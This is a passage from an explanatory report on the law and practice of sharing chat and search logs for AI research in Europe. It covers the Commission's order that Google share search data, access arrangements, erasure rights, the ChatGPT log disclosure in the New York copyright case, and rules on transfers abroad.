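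The threshold of 1,000 is a minimum. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

All five invented queries would probably pass, because their words are common enough across Europe. "Ilse Brandt cello" would pass only if more than 50 people had searched for that full name. PPC Land reports that the threshold for rare parts removes 10% to 20% of unique queries, and that doubling it to 100 people would remove less than 10 percentage points more.

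Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* identifies a weakness in the method. A query made entirely of common words can still be unique. For example, a colleague might guess who typed "Can a cello teacher with MS keep working", even though the query is short and contains no rare words. The other steps limit the damage, because the colleague would see the person's location only as a large region and could not easily find their other searches.

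### Contracts and audits

The Commission relies on contracts to deal with the remaining risk. Recipients must keep the data in a separate computing environment, use them only to improve their search engines and delete them after 13 months. They may not pass the data on, link them to other data or try to identify anyone. Desfontaines notes that even a failed attempt to identify someone breaks the contract.

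To qualify, a company must have run a search engine in the EU for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Either way, it needs an average of at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. An independent auditor must approve its safeguards before it receives the full dataset, check them again within six months, and then every year. The Commission can order extra audits if it suspects a breach. A university research group cannot get the data through this scheme, either from Google or from a recipient.

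### Chatbots and AI training

A chatbot that searches the web counts as a search engine under the decision. PPC Land reports that the Commission thinks a chatbot's search component works like any other because it also crawls, indexes and ranks web pages. Google had argued that chatbots are virtual assistants. Google must share searches made in AI Mode, its conversational search feature, but only the first query of each session. The Commission has left data from Gemini, Google's chatbot, for later talks.

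The European Commission states that recipients "cannot use the data to train general-purpose AI models". The decision lets them use it to improve a chatbot's search and its "grounding", which means fetching web pages to base an answer on. According to PPC Land, a footnote excludes training the general-purpose language model underneath the chatbot. Recipients may train narrower models, such as one that ranks results. Before using any such model, they must test that it does not reproduce the data in a way that could expose the people who searched.

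A company could therefore train a small model to correct spelling in searches, but could not add the queries to its main language model's training data. It is less clear whether it could fine-tune the main model to write better search queries. Desfontaines reads the ban as also covering the fine-tuning of general-purpose models, but the testing duty includes "chatbot models" among the models a recipient might fine-tune. Given this uncertainty, a careful company would train a separate model for search.

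### What the EDPB asked for

The EDPB commented on the Commission's draft in a letter that its chair, Talus, sent on 5 May 2026. It welcomed several of the technical measures but stressed that its comments were not a general endorsement. It mainly wanted the decision to state that technical measures play a "prominent role" and that contracts deal only with the remaining risk.

The Commission adopted the first request almost word for word. The draft had said that technical measures reduce the risk to a "residual level". The final text, as quoted by Wolters Kluwer, instead gives them "a prominent role". The Commission's published explanation also describes the contracts as a complement to the technical measures, in line with the second request.

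The EDPB also warned that admitting chatbots could affect how recipients reuse the data and how someone might identify people in them. It had at first understood that recipients could train any AI model on the data, but the final decision excludes general-purpose models and adds the duty to test the others. The EDPB wanted close monitoring, and the Commission will review the measures every two years. The EDPB also asked the Commission to consider how the measures should change if Google shares more kinds of data. That request is still open and will matter once the talks turn to Gemini.

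### Whether "anonymised" means the same as in the GDPR

Google and the Commission disagree about whose identity Google must protect. The Commission holds that Google must protect only the identity of the person who searched. If someone looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, Google has to conceal who did so but can leave Mbappé's name in the query. The shared dataset therefore still contains personal data, and each recipient is a controller of that data under the GDPR. PPC Land reports that Google's own method tried to remove all personal data from the text, which is partly why it discarded so much.

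Google and the Commission also disagree about how Google may anonymise the data. Google argues that the GDPR's standard applies, so identification must be practically impossible before the data leave its systems, and that contracts cannot make up for weak technical measures. It adds that recipients already hold search logs on many of the same people and will inevitably combine them with Google's. The Commission considers technical measures and contracts together, and cites draft guidelines that it wrote with the EDPB. Under those guidelines, Google should choose the method of anonymisation that keeps the data most useful.

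Wolters Kluwer sides with Google on the standard, though it thinks the final measures come closer to meeting it. It argues that if the DMA had its own, lower standard, lawmakers could weaken data protection whenever another interest seemed important enough. MediaLaws, a law blog, criticised the draft on similar grounds and called for one coherent approach under the GDPR. By contrast, Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* warns that dominant companies can use privacy as a pretext for keeping data from competitors. Google has that motive, but its legal argument could still be right.

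The two standards are closer than the dispute suggests. The DMA's preamble defines anonymous data in much the same words as the GDPR's, and the EDPB's letter applies the threshold from *EDPS v SRB*, under which the overall risk of identification must be insignificant. The main difference is in how much risk the technical measures can leave for the contracts to remove. Desfontaines and the Commission treat that risk as too high if an attacker could do any of the following:

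- choose a particular person and have a significant chance of finding some of their searches with high certainty;
- choose a search at random and have a significant chance of identifying who made it with high certainty;
- identify large numbers of people with high certainty by fairly simple methods.

A dataset with a few identifiable searches would pass this test, although one identifiable person is normally enough for the GDPR to apply to a whole file. The Commission's case therefore depends on the contracts being strong enough to protect the few people who could be identified.

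### Google's tests and its court challenge

Google's best-known objection is that its security team needed less than two hours to identify users in data processed under the draft. Google scientist Sergei Vassilvitskii made this claim to Reuters, according to TechRadar. The Commission replied that Google had tested the measures for at least two months, with 10 to 15 engineers and without any of the safeguards the contracts require. It also objected that Google had picked worst cases instead of measuring how often an attack would succeed.

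Two experts working for the Commission tried to work out which searches came from the same person. PPC Land reports that, in groups of 1,000 searches, their success rate was as low as 10% for searches on similar topics and close to chance for unrelated ones. Google criticised them for concentrating on English and on searches from a single day. Google also found an error in their report. For very similar searches in groups of 5,000, the report gave a success rate of 20%, but the correct figure was about 50%.

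These results are compatible, since Google's tests suggest that some people were identifiable under the draft, while the Commission's suggest that building profiles of many people would be difficult. Google's work also led the Commission to strengthen the draft by raising the minimum group size from 50 users to 1,000, enlarging the regions and removing the web addresses of adverts. Neither set of tests shows how well the final measures would protect people if a recipient broke its contract and compared the data with its own logs.

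In May 2026 Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar common one. The Commission found that this could change a query's meaning. In its example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", so a rival would no longer know that the person wanted a bus. The Commission also calculated that fewer than 10% of unique queries would keep their original wording over 13 months.

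On 29 September 2026 Google announced that it had challenged the decision. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* (2026) quotes Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, warning of "irreversible harm to user privacy". The case is before the General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google has also asked for the order to be suspended while the case is pending. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. Unless it suspends the order, Google must start sharing the data in January 2027.

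### Why a university cannot copy the method

The same legal reasoning does not apply to a university that wants to share its own logs using moderate technical measures and a strict contract. In Talus's letter, the EDPB accepts contracts as part of anonymisation here when they derive from "legally binding requirements" that the Commission has imposed on Google. The Commission can impose such requirements only on the large platforms that the DMA calls gatekeepers. A university's contract is a private agreement that the parties can relax or fail to enforce.

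The supervision would also be hard to reproduce. Recipients of Google's data pay for yearly audits, answer to the Commission and could lose access to data their business needs. A university that sent logs to another lab would rarely have the money or authority to check what the lab did with them.

The thresholds also depend on Google's size. The invented lab has 1,000 volunteers, so a group of 1,000 people with the same region, language and device type would have to include all of them. A word would need to appear in the records of more than 50 volunteers, which is over 5% of the lab's total but a tiny fraction of Google's users. Hardly any of the lab's conversations would pass that rule, and a 75-character limit would remove most of those that did.

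The lab can still test its app logs against the Commission's three descriptions of a successful attack before sharing the logs with the second university. Passing would be good evidence that the risk is low, but the lab should keep treating the logs as personal data unless they also pass the GDPR's ordinary test.

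## Choosing who gets access and on what terms

Editing rarely makes emails or conversations anonymous, so the holder also has to control who uses them and what those people can take away. The holder can let anyone download the records, or give copies only to people who sign an agreement. It can also keep the records in a secure processing environment, where approved researchers analyse data they cannot download. Alternatively, researchers can send their code to the holder, which runs it on the records and returns the results.

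### What each kind of access allows

| | Open download | Download under an agreement | Secure processing environment | Code sent to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder still controls | Only its own copy | Who receives a copy, and on what terms | Users, software and everything that leaves | The records and the code that runs on them |
| Reading examples | Yes | Yes | Usually | No, or only synthetic ones |
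| Training on GPUs, the chips used for AI | On any machine | On the recipient's machines | Only if the holder provides them | On the holder's machines |
| Taking away the trained model | Yes | If the agreement allows it | After a check, if at all | Only if the holder releases it |
| Main cost | Hosting, plus the risk to the people in the data | Checking applicants and following up | Computers, security and staff | Engineering, and slow debugging |

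The value of an agreement depends on who signs it. If a web form admits anyone who ticks a box, the data holder gets only an email address, which may be false. The holder can contact a university that signs and, if necessary, sue it, but still can't see what happens on the university's computers.

A secure environment solves that problem but can make machine-learning work awkward. Researchers need to bring in an existing model, install software, run GPUs for hours or days and read the examples that the model gets wrong. An environment built for statistics may not support all of this. If it blocks internet access, researchers also cannot test a commercial chatbot that runs on its maker's servers.

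Deciding whether a trained model can leave is especially hard. Staff can read a table of results to see whether it describes anyone, but they can't check a file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, by reading it. If the invented lab's 200,000 conversations averaged 1,000 words, they would take up about 1.2 gigabytes. A model with 4 billion parameters typically takes up about 8 gigabytes, so someone could hide the whole collection in a file of the expected size. The model may also have memorised passages without anyone intending it.

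Checking exports also takes time. If ten teams each request two exports a month and each check takes two hours, the holder needs about a quarter of a full-time post for this alone.

Sending code to the data works best for well-defined tests. A researcher can write the code using synthetic examples, and the data holder can inspect it before running it. But researchers can't easily find out why a model misinterpreted a conversation without reading it.

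Federated training applies the same idea to several holders. A coordinator sends them all the same model, and each trains it on its own records and returns the changed weights. The coordinator averages these weights, sends out the new version and repeats the process. The records stay with their holders, but the returned weights can reveal some of the text used in training, so the holders cannot assume that the weights are anonymous. Each holder also needs GPUs, data in a compatible format and someone to fix failures. The invented lab has all its conversations in one place, so it would gain nothing from federated training unless another group had similar conversations that it could not share.

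### Who is responsible

An organisation can be responsible for records even when they stay in another organisation's database. In an example from the EDPB's draft guidelines on research, several hospitals, a drug company and a research institute write a study protocol together and query the hospitals' separate databases through one interface. All of them are joint controllers for the study, including partners that hold no patient records. When the drug company later starts its own project to develop a medicine, it is the sole controller for that project.

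Organisations are joint controllers if they decide the purpose and essential methods together, so that the processing could not happen without each of them. Agreeing to follow someone else's finished protocol may not be enough, and can indicate that an organisation is a processor.

Joint controllers need an arrangement that sets out each one's responsibilities, and they must make its main points available to data subjects. They can rely on different legal bases. Whatever the arrangement says, data subjects can exercise their rights against any of the controllers. If the invented lab and the second university ran a joint study, a volunteer could send an erasure request to either, so both would need staff who could handle it.

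A processor needs a contract and must follow the controller's instructions. A computing centre that runs a secure environment for the lab would usually be a processor. If the US company labelled conversations for the lab but kept some to improve its own product, it would break the GDPR and become the controller for that use.

### When an impact assessment is compulsory

A controller must complete a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing likely to create a high risk for people. Article 35 of the GDPR lists three cases: large-scale use of special categories or criminal records, large-scale systematic monitoring of public places, and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. National authorities publish lists of further cases. Under guidelines from 2017, which the EDPB's draft still cites, processing also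 normally needs an assessment if it shows two of nine warning signs. These include highly personal data, large scale, combined datasets and new technology.

Although 1,000 volunteers may not count as "large scale", the lab should do the assessment because it wants to train a language model on 200,000 conversations, many of them about health.

The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. The EDPB wants researchers to consider whether partners could re-identify people, what publication could reveal and how the research might affect data subjects' families and friends. The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) also has sections for processors, their subcontractors and secondary uses. The template was a consultation draft, but the EDPB (2026) encouraged organisations to use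 it straight away.

The lab should assess the risk of each kind of access separately, because a name left in the data by mistake might do little harm in a secure environment but much more in an open download. If the risk remains high despite the safeguards, the lab must consult the data protection authority before it begins. A reviewer should be wary of an assessment that covers only the lab's own study or was written after the first copy of the data was shared.

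### What the agreement should contain

The GDPR does not generally require a contract between separate controllers, but a holder that shares personal records without one has little control over their use. The agreement should include these clauses:

| Clause | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Use the data only for the named project | A research dataset becoming training data for a product |
| Give access only to named people | Copies spreading through a department |
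| Do not try to identify anyone or link the data to other sources, and report any accidental recognition | Matching records to public profiles, or investigating a person someone happens to recognise |
| Do not pass the data on, which includes pasting them into outside online tools | A researcher disclosing conversations to a chatbot company while asking for help with the analysis |
| Treat annotated copies, synthetic text and model weights as covered until the holder releases them | The data leaving in another form |
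| Delete a person's records within 14 days of the holder's request | Withdrawn records surviving in a partner's copy |
| Report a security breach within 24 hours | The holder learning too late to warn people |
| Tell the holder about any court order or official demand for the data, if the law allows | Disclosure before the holder can object |
| Delete everything by a fixed date and confirm it in writing | Forgotten copies on old drives |
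| Allow audits, and pay a penalty for serious breaches | Promises that nobody can check or enforce |

The periods of 14 days and 24 hours are suggestions, not legal limits. The EDPB lists contractual penalties for attempted re-identification among the possible safeguards. A contract binds only the parties to it, so it offers no protection against someone who steals the data. It also achieves little if the holder never checks whether recipients are complying. At a minimum, the holder should ask each recipient once a year where its copies are and who can open them.

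### When someone changes their mind

Suppose Ilse, the cello teacher among the volunteers, asks the lab to delete her conversations after it has shared them with two research groups. The lab looks up her code in its key, deletes her records and sends the code to both groups so they can delete their copies. Article 19 of the GDPR requires the lab to tell every recipient about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If Ilse asks who the recipients are, the lab must tell her.

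This works only if the shared files still contain codes. Removing the codes makes it harder to link a volunteer's conversations, but also harder to find those conversations again. The lab can give each research group a different set of codes and keep the list that connects them. The groups cannot use the codes to match their files with each other, but the lab can still find Ilse's records in each group's files. According to the EDPB, agreements should ensure that the original controller either provides the information needed to find someone's data or handles the request itself.

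Ilse's rights depend partly on the lab's legal basis for using her data. If that basis is consent, she can withdraw it, and the lab then needs another basis to keep her data. If the lab relies on a public-interest task but promised to respect volunteers' consent as a safeguard, it has to keep that promise. The consent form should therefore state exactly what will happen to data the lab has already shared or analysed when a volunteer withdraws.

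The GDPR allows a controller to refuse to erase data if doing so would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB interprets this exception strictly and expects a separate decision on each request. A refusal is easier to justify in a small study, where each person matters to the result, or in the middle of a study that follows people over time. In one EDPB example, a software developer who has changed his first name asks a research institute to delete an old entry that names him. The institute studies the program's history and needs to know who worked on it at each point, so it can refuse.

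The invented lab would rarely have such a good reason. Ilse's 200 conversations are 0.1% of its collection. The lab can run its analysis without them, and if the result barely changes, it has no good reason to refuse. It might still need a locked copy of the original data so that others can verify a published result, but it would have to show that her records were strictly necessary for that.

People can also object to processing based on public interest or legitimate interest, for reasons relating to their own situation. This right matters most for people such as Marta, whose colleague pasted her email about chemotherapy into a chatbot, because they never gave consent and so cannot withdraw it. The controller must consider the person's circumstances even when it could reject the objection because the research serves a public interest. The EDPB gives the examples of someone with a rare disease,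 who may be identifiable from pseudonymised data, and someone related to one of the researchers.

National law can restrict some of these rights further, as Denmark's does for data used only in research. Erasing records from a dataset also does not settle what to do about a model already trained on them.

#### Why open release makes this so difficult

If a controller has published data that it must erase, Article 17 requires it to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants their copies deleted. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. If a lab offered the data as an open download, it may not know who has a copy. It can replace the file and post a notice, but people who downloaded the old version have no reason to return to the page.

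AOL took its search logs offline within days of publishing them, after privacy complaints. By then, other people had copied the file and put it on their own websites. The Enron emails are a similar case. A US energy regulator published them in 2003 after investigating the company, and they became a standard dataset for research on email. The version that Carnegie Mellon University distributes leaves out some messages at the request of affected employees, but this does not remove them from copies of the original release.

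### The ChatGPT logs in the New York lawsuit

A copyright case in New York has given outsiders access to a far larger collection of conversations than any university lab holds, without the users' consent. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI, and other news organisations joined the case. The publishers wanted to examine ChatGPT conversations to see how often the chatbot reproduced their work.

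In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI objects that the order covered chats users had chosen to delete. The GDPR also lets a controller refuse erasure when it needs the data for legal claims, so a lawsuit between other parties can override a person's right to have their conversations deleted.

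In their later request for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say they first asked for 120 million conversations. They accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the news organisations' work. On 7 November 2025, Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in December she refused to reconsider, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in early January 2026.

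Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that Wang thought even conversations without the plaintiffs' content could be relevant to OpenAI's defence. She found that users were sufficiently protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order on how the parties could use the evidence. OpenAI says it also restricted copying and printing. The court was weighing users' privacy against the value of the evidence, so its decision does not mean the conversations would be anonymous under the GDPR.

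The first attempt to de-identify the sample removed too much. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI used an AI tool that made more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation, and Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. That version still lacked some of the news organisations' names and web addresses, which they needed to search for. Before masking anything, a holder should agree with researchers on which details must be kept.

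The sample also changed after the parties chose it. OpenAI replaced over a million conversations because of deletions and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The news organisations argue that this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched their pages from the web. A research team would face a milder version of this problem if many volunteers withdrew. It should record what it removed and whether the remaining data still represent the original group.

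Access to OpenAI's training data was more restricted. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts had to use laptops in a room in San Francisco. They complained of nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week and of software that OpenAI would not install. They also accused its engineers of erasing their search results. OpenAI replied that the Times had requested the change that wiped a temporary drive, and that no data were lost. Whoever was at fault, a secure environment needs backups of users' work and a list of software agreed before users arrive.

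On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld report in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) that the parties were to discuss privacy safeguards in a confidential conference.

In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting evidence and concealing that it could already search its logs. OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the court had not decided the main copyright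 dispute by 2 November either. The disclosure doesn't help other researchers, because the conversations are evidence under a protective order.

### Access terms for the invented lab

The lab should keep the training and test sets in a secure processing environment with GPUs. The second university can have a copy of the reduced app logs under an agreement with the clauses above, because those logs are much less revealing than conversations.

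| | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers with a specific project, ethical approval and their institution's signature | The same researchers, and developers who agree that the lab will publish their model's scores |
| What they can read | The masked conversations that their project needs | Researchers can read the edited conversations; developers see only scores and types of error |
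| How they work | They train models inside the environment | They submit a model, and the lab runs the test |
| What can leave | Results, and model weights only after the lab has tested them for personal data | Scores and error counts, but no conversations |
| If a volunteer withdraws | The lab deletes their records and leaves them out of later training | The lab removes their conversations and gives the test set a new version number |
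| When access ends | When the project ends, or after two years if that is sooner | After each test, or at the end of an approved study |

The lab could also publish 50 entirely invented conversations so that anyone can see the format and prepare their code. Keeping the real test set private also prevents developers from accidentally training on the questions, which would inflate their scores.

Testing a commercial chatbot needs a separate arrangement, because it usually means sending the conversations to the chatbot's provider. The lab should send them only if the provider agrees to act as a processor, to delete the conversations after the test and not to train on them. If the provider is outside Europe, the GDPR's rules on international transfers also apply.

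Withdrawals should cause little trouble for the test set. Each volunteer contributed two of the 2,000 conversations, so one withdrawal can change a model's score by at most 0.1 percentage points. The lab can honour the request and still compare new results with old ones, as long as every published score is labelled with the version of the test set.

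## Sending records abroad and working under other countries' laws

Before a lab gives anyone outside the European Economic Area (EEA) access to personal data, it needs a transfer tool as well as a legal basis and an access agreement. The EEA consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The recipient's own law may also treat research quite differently, which affects what the recipient can promise.

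### When the GDPR applies outside Europe

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to any organisation that processes personal data in the context of the activities of an EU establishment, wherever the data and the data subjects are. A Dutch university has to follow it even when it uses a server in Singapore to study the chats of volunteers in India.

The GDPR applies to an organisation with no establishment in the EU if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour there. An American lab that pays people in Lisbon to install an app that logs their phone use is monitoring them, so it normally has to appoint a representative in the EU. Citizenship makes no difference, so the rule protects an American student in Lisbon but not a Portuguese student in Boston.

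The law is less clear for a foreign lab that analyses Europeans' old conversations once. Under the EDPB's 2019 guidelines on territorial scope, whether such an analysis counts as monitoring depends partly on the controller's purpose and any profiling. Counting spelling mistakes across a collection is probably not monitoring, but building a profile of each author probably is.

### How records may leave

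*Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) describes a transfer as disclosing personal data held under the GDPR to a recipient outside the EEA, or making them available to one. A partner in Toronto who logs into a secure processing environment in Ghent therefore receives a transfer, even though no file leaves Belgium. A volunteer who uploads her own chat history directly to an American lab does not make a transfer in this sense, because the transfer rules bind controllers and processors.

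The simplest tool is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data essentially as well as the EU does. Researchers can then send data there as they would to another member state. According to Rijo, the list in September 2026 included the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, but not India or China. Brazil joined in January 2026, less than five months after the Commission asked the EDPB for its opinion.

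Some adequacy decisions cover only some organisations in a country and can exclude universities. The decision for Canada covers only commercial organisations subject to the country's private-sector privacy law. The decision for Japan, as adopted in 2019, excluded universities that process data for academic studies. A lab should read the decision itself, because a list of countries will not show these gaps.

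Without an adequacy decision, most labs use standard contractual clauses, a model contract that the Commission last revised in 2021. The parties cannot weaken the clauses and must assess whether the recipient's national law would prevent it from honouring them. If it might, they need extra technical protection. Encryption gives little protection in this kind of research, because the recipient has to decrypt the conversations to read them. It is more useful to replace identifiers with codes and keep the key to those codes in Europe. An American state university may be unable to sign the clauses, because they require it to accept the jurisdiction of an EU member state's courts. If both parties are public universities, they can instead ask a data protection authority to approve their own arrangement.

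Two developments in 2026 slightly widened the choice. In April the EDPB approved the Europrivacy certification scheme as the first European seal that can serve as a transfer tool, and recipients not subject to the GDPR can apply for it. In November the EDPB supported the Commission's view that a recipient under the standard clauses may, subject to conditions, use model clauses from the Council of Europe or the Ibero-American data protection network to pass data on.

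Article 49 also allows a transfer if the volunteer explicitly consents after the lab has explained the risks, though her consent covers only her own data. A public university cannot rely on consent when it exercises public powers. Article 49 also allows transfers for important reasons of public interest, which EU or national law must recognise. German regulators' guidance on medical research accepts consent and public interest only in limited cases, according to JD Supra's *New German Authority Guidelines Set Gold Standard for Data Transfers*. These exceptions might cover a single urgent transfer, but not the sharing of a dataset that a partner will use for three years.

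### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

The Commission's adequacy decision for the United States covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. They certify to the Department of Commerce every year that they follow the framework's privacy principles. To be eligible, an organisation must be subject to the enforcement powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Department of Transportation or another approved body (Federal Register, 2026).

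Most American universities therefore cannot join. The EDPB's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework F.A.Q. for European businesses* (2026) gives non-profits outside the two agencies' jurisdiction as an example of organisations that cannot certify. It does not mention universities, but most are non-profit or state-run, and the FTC's general powers over companies do not normally cover either kind. A for-profit university or a university's commercial subsidiary might qualify. Transfers to other universities usually rely on the standard clauses.

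The framework was still valid in late 2026, but it faces two threats. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the adequacy decision and lost in September 2025. His appeal to the CJEU (case C-703/25 P; EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025) was pending in November. He argues that the American court that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance is not independent, and that intelligence agencies can collect data in bulk without adequate safeguards.

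The other threat comes from *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the US Supreme Court held on 29 June 2026 that the president can dismiss the FTC's commissioners without cause. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, Talus (2026) asked the European Commission to assess the consequences, because the adequacy decision expressly relies on the commissioners' protection from dismissal. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that the FTC no longer meets the European standard of independence.

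*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that the framework's American director expects the ruling to have no practical effect, since the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. A Commission official stressed that the ruling concerns the framework's commercial side and does not affect the other transfer tools. The director's argument addresses whether the FTC can act, but not whether it can act against the president's wishes, which independence is meant to allow. Max Schrems, whose cases ended the two previous arrangements in 2015 and 2020, was preparing a new challenge.

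More than 3,700 organisations had joined by November, and a lab can lawfully rely on their certifications until the CJEU or the Commission ends the framework. The lab should still prepare standard clauses as a fallback. These would be largely unaffected if the framework ended because of the FTC, but if the cause were American surveillance, the lab would have to reassess the clauses, as many organisations did after the 2020 judgment.

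### Why an open download has no suitable tool

Each of these tools depends on knowing who the recipient is. A lab that posts conversations for anyone to download cannot sign clauses with unknown recipients, check their certification or assess the law of every country they might be in.

A lab that advertises a dataset to researchers worldwide would be unwise to rely on *Lindqvist*, in which the CJEU held that a person who put data on a web page hosted in the EU had not transferred them abroad just because people elsewhere could open it. That case was decided under the previous law and concerned a parish worker's home page, whereas the lab intends foreign recipients to copy its data. If the lab uploads the file to a hosting site run by an American company, it has made a transfer to that company in any case. A download form that identifies applicants and their countries makes a lawful transfer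 possible, but the dataset is then no longer open.

### Coded data and *EDPS v SRB*

Under *EDPS v SRB*, coded records might not be personal data for a recipient that cannot identify anyone from them. The case did not involve sending data abroad, so it is still unsettled whether the GDPR's transfer rules apply to sending such records to Boston.

The argument against applying the transfer rules is that they exist to keep people protected after their data go abroad, but a recipient that cannot realistically identify anyone can do little to fulfil the clauses' duties to individuals. The EDPB accepts a version of this argument in its draft on research, where it says that the contractual duty to help with data subjects' requests presupposes that the recipient can identify them. The argument for applying the rules is that the data are still personal for the sender, which holds the key. The CJEU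 assessed the duty to name recipients from the sender's perspective, and the duty to protect exported data also falls on the sender.

Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* lists transfers among the provisions raised at the EDPB's event on the judgment. Until the EDPB or a court settles whether coded records need a transfer tool, a lab should use one. To argue that none is needed, a lab would also have to consider whether foreign authorities could demand the records and identify people using their own data, even if the recipient has good intentions.

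### Seven other regimes

The law of a foreign partner's country determines what the partner may collect, reuse and disclose. The table simplifies these rules. Its last column covers companies that carry private messages, not volunteers who donate their own.

| | Reuse for research | Commercial AI research | Private messages held by a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Allowed with a legal basis and safeguards | Counts if it is genuinely scientific | Consent of sender and recipient |
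| United Kingdom | Allowed with safeguards, but harder for data collected with consent | Counts if it can reasonably be described as scientific | Consent of sender and recipient |
| United States | Often unregulated if researchers cannot readily identify people | Mostly outside research rules | Consent of one side is enough under federal law |
| Japan | Broad exceptions for academic institutions | A company's own research does not usually qualify | No general research exception |
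| South Korea | Allowed without consent if pseudonymised | Counts | No general research exception |
| Brazil | Allowed for public and non-profit research bodies | Companies need another legal basis | Consent or a court order |
| India | Exempt if it meets set standards and leads to no decision about a particular person | Not excluded | No general research exception |
| China | Usually needs consent | No general exemption | No general research exception |

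#### The United Kingdom

The UK's rules began as a copy of the GDPR, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed them, and most of its data protection changes took effect in February 2026. Research now qualifies if it "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether or not it is commercial. Companies can meet this test more easily than the EDPB's six factors, because it does not mention publication or independence. The company with the undocumented chatbot would have a better case under UK law than under EU law, though it would still have to show that its work was scientific. The act also lets people consent to an area of research.

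British law is looser only in some respects. A controller that collected data with consent will usually need fresh consent to use it for a new purpose, and research must not be likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 makes it an offence to intercept messages without lawful authority, including messages stored on a provider's system. If consent is the basis for that authority, both the sender and the recipient must give it.

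#### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, requires ethics review mainly for studies that federal agencies fund or conduct. When researchers reuse existing records, the rule applies only if they can readily identify the people in them. It often doesn't cover a university team that receives coded chats without the key, or a company that pays for its own research.

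About twenty US states have general privacy acts, which mostly bind businesses. California's excludes de-identified information, but Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, notes that a business must publicly commit not to re-identify anyone and bind every recipient to the same terms by contract. Under federal health privacy law, a hospital can instead follow a checklist, removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and any postcode area with 20,000 people or fewer, as long as it does not know that the remaining information could identify someone. That law does not cover conversations about illness that a volunteer gives to a computer science lab. A story about a small-town cello teacher could pass the checklist and still be personal data in Europe.

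The US Stored Communications Act lets an email provider disclose the content of a message with the consent of the sender or a recipient, so a mailbox owner alone can authorise a disclosure that would need both sides' consent in the EU. The provider can also give the addresses and times of messages to anyone except a government body, which may include a state university. Some state laws are stricter, such as California's, which requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.

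The United States is stricter than the EU on some data exports. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has prohibited or restricted giving certain bulk data about Americans, such as health records and precise locations, to China and several other countries. The rule applies even to anonymised data, which the GDPR does not cover.

#### Japan and South Korea

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information gives universities more freedom than companies to use personal data for research. An academic institution can reuse personal data for academic research, and a company can give it data for that purpose without consent, unless this would unjustly harm the people concerned. These exceptions do not usually cover a company's own laboratory. The company can pseudonymise its records and use them internally for a new purpose, but it generally cannot share the pseudonymised records with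 others. In 2025 the regulator proposed removing the consent requirement for some sharing where the recipient will only produce statistics, which could include AI development. A lab should check the status of that reform before relying on the older rules. The Telecommunications Business Act separately protects the secrecy of messages.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act is looser for companies. It lets anyone process pseudonymised data without consent for scientific research, which it defines to include technological development and privately funded work. But only a designated institution may combine datasets from different controllers, and deliberate re-identification is a crime. A 2026 amendment raised the maximum penalty for the most serious breaches from 3% to 10% of turnover.

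Scatter Lab, a Korean start-up, trained a chatbot called Iruda on private KakaoTalk messages that people had uploaded to its relationship advice app. In 2021 the Korean regulator fined it 103.3 million won, finding that a vague reference to developing new services did not amount to consent. The company had also posted sample conversations on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The research exception did not cover this because the samples still contained identifying details.

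#### Brazil, India and China

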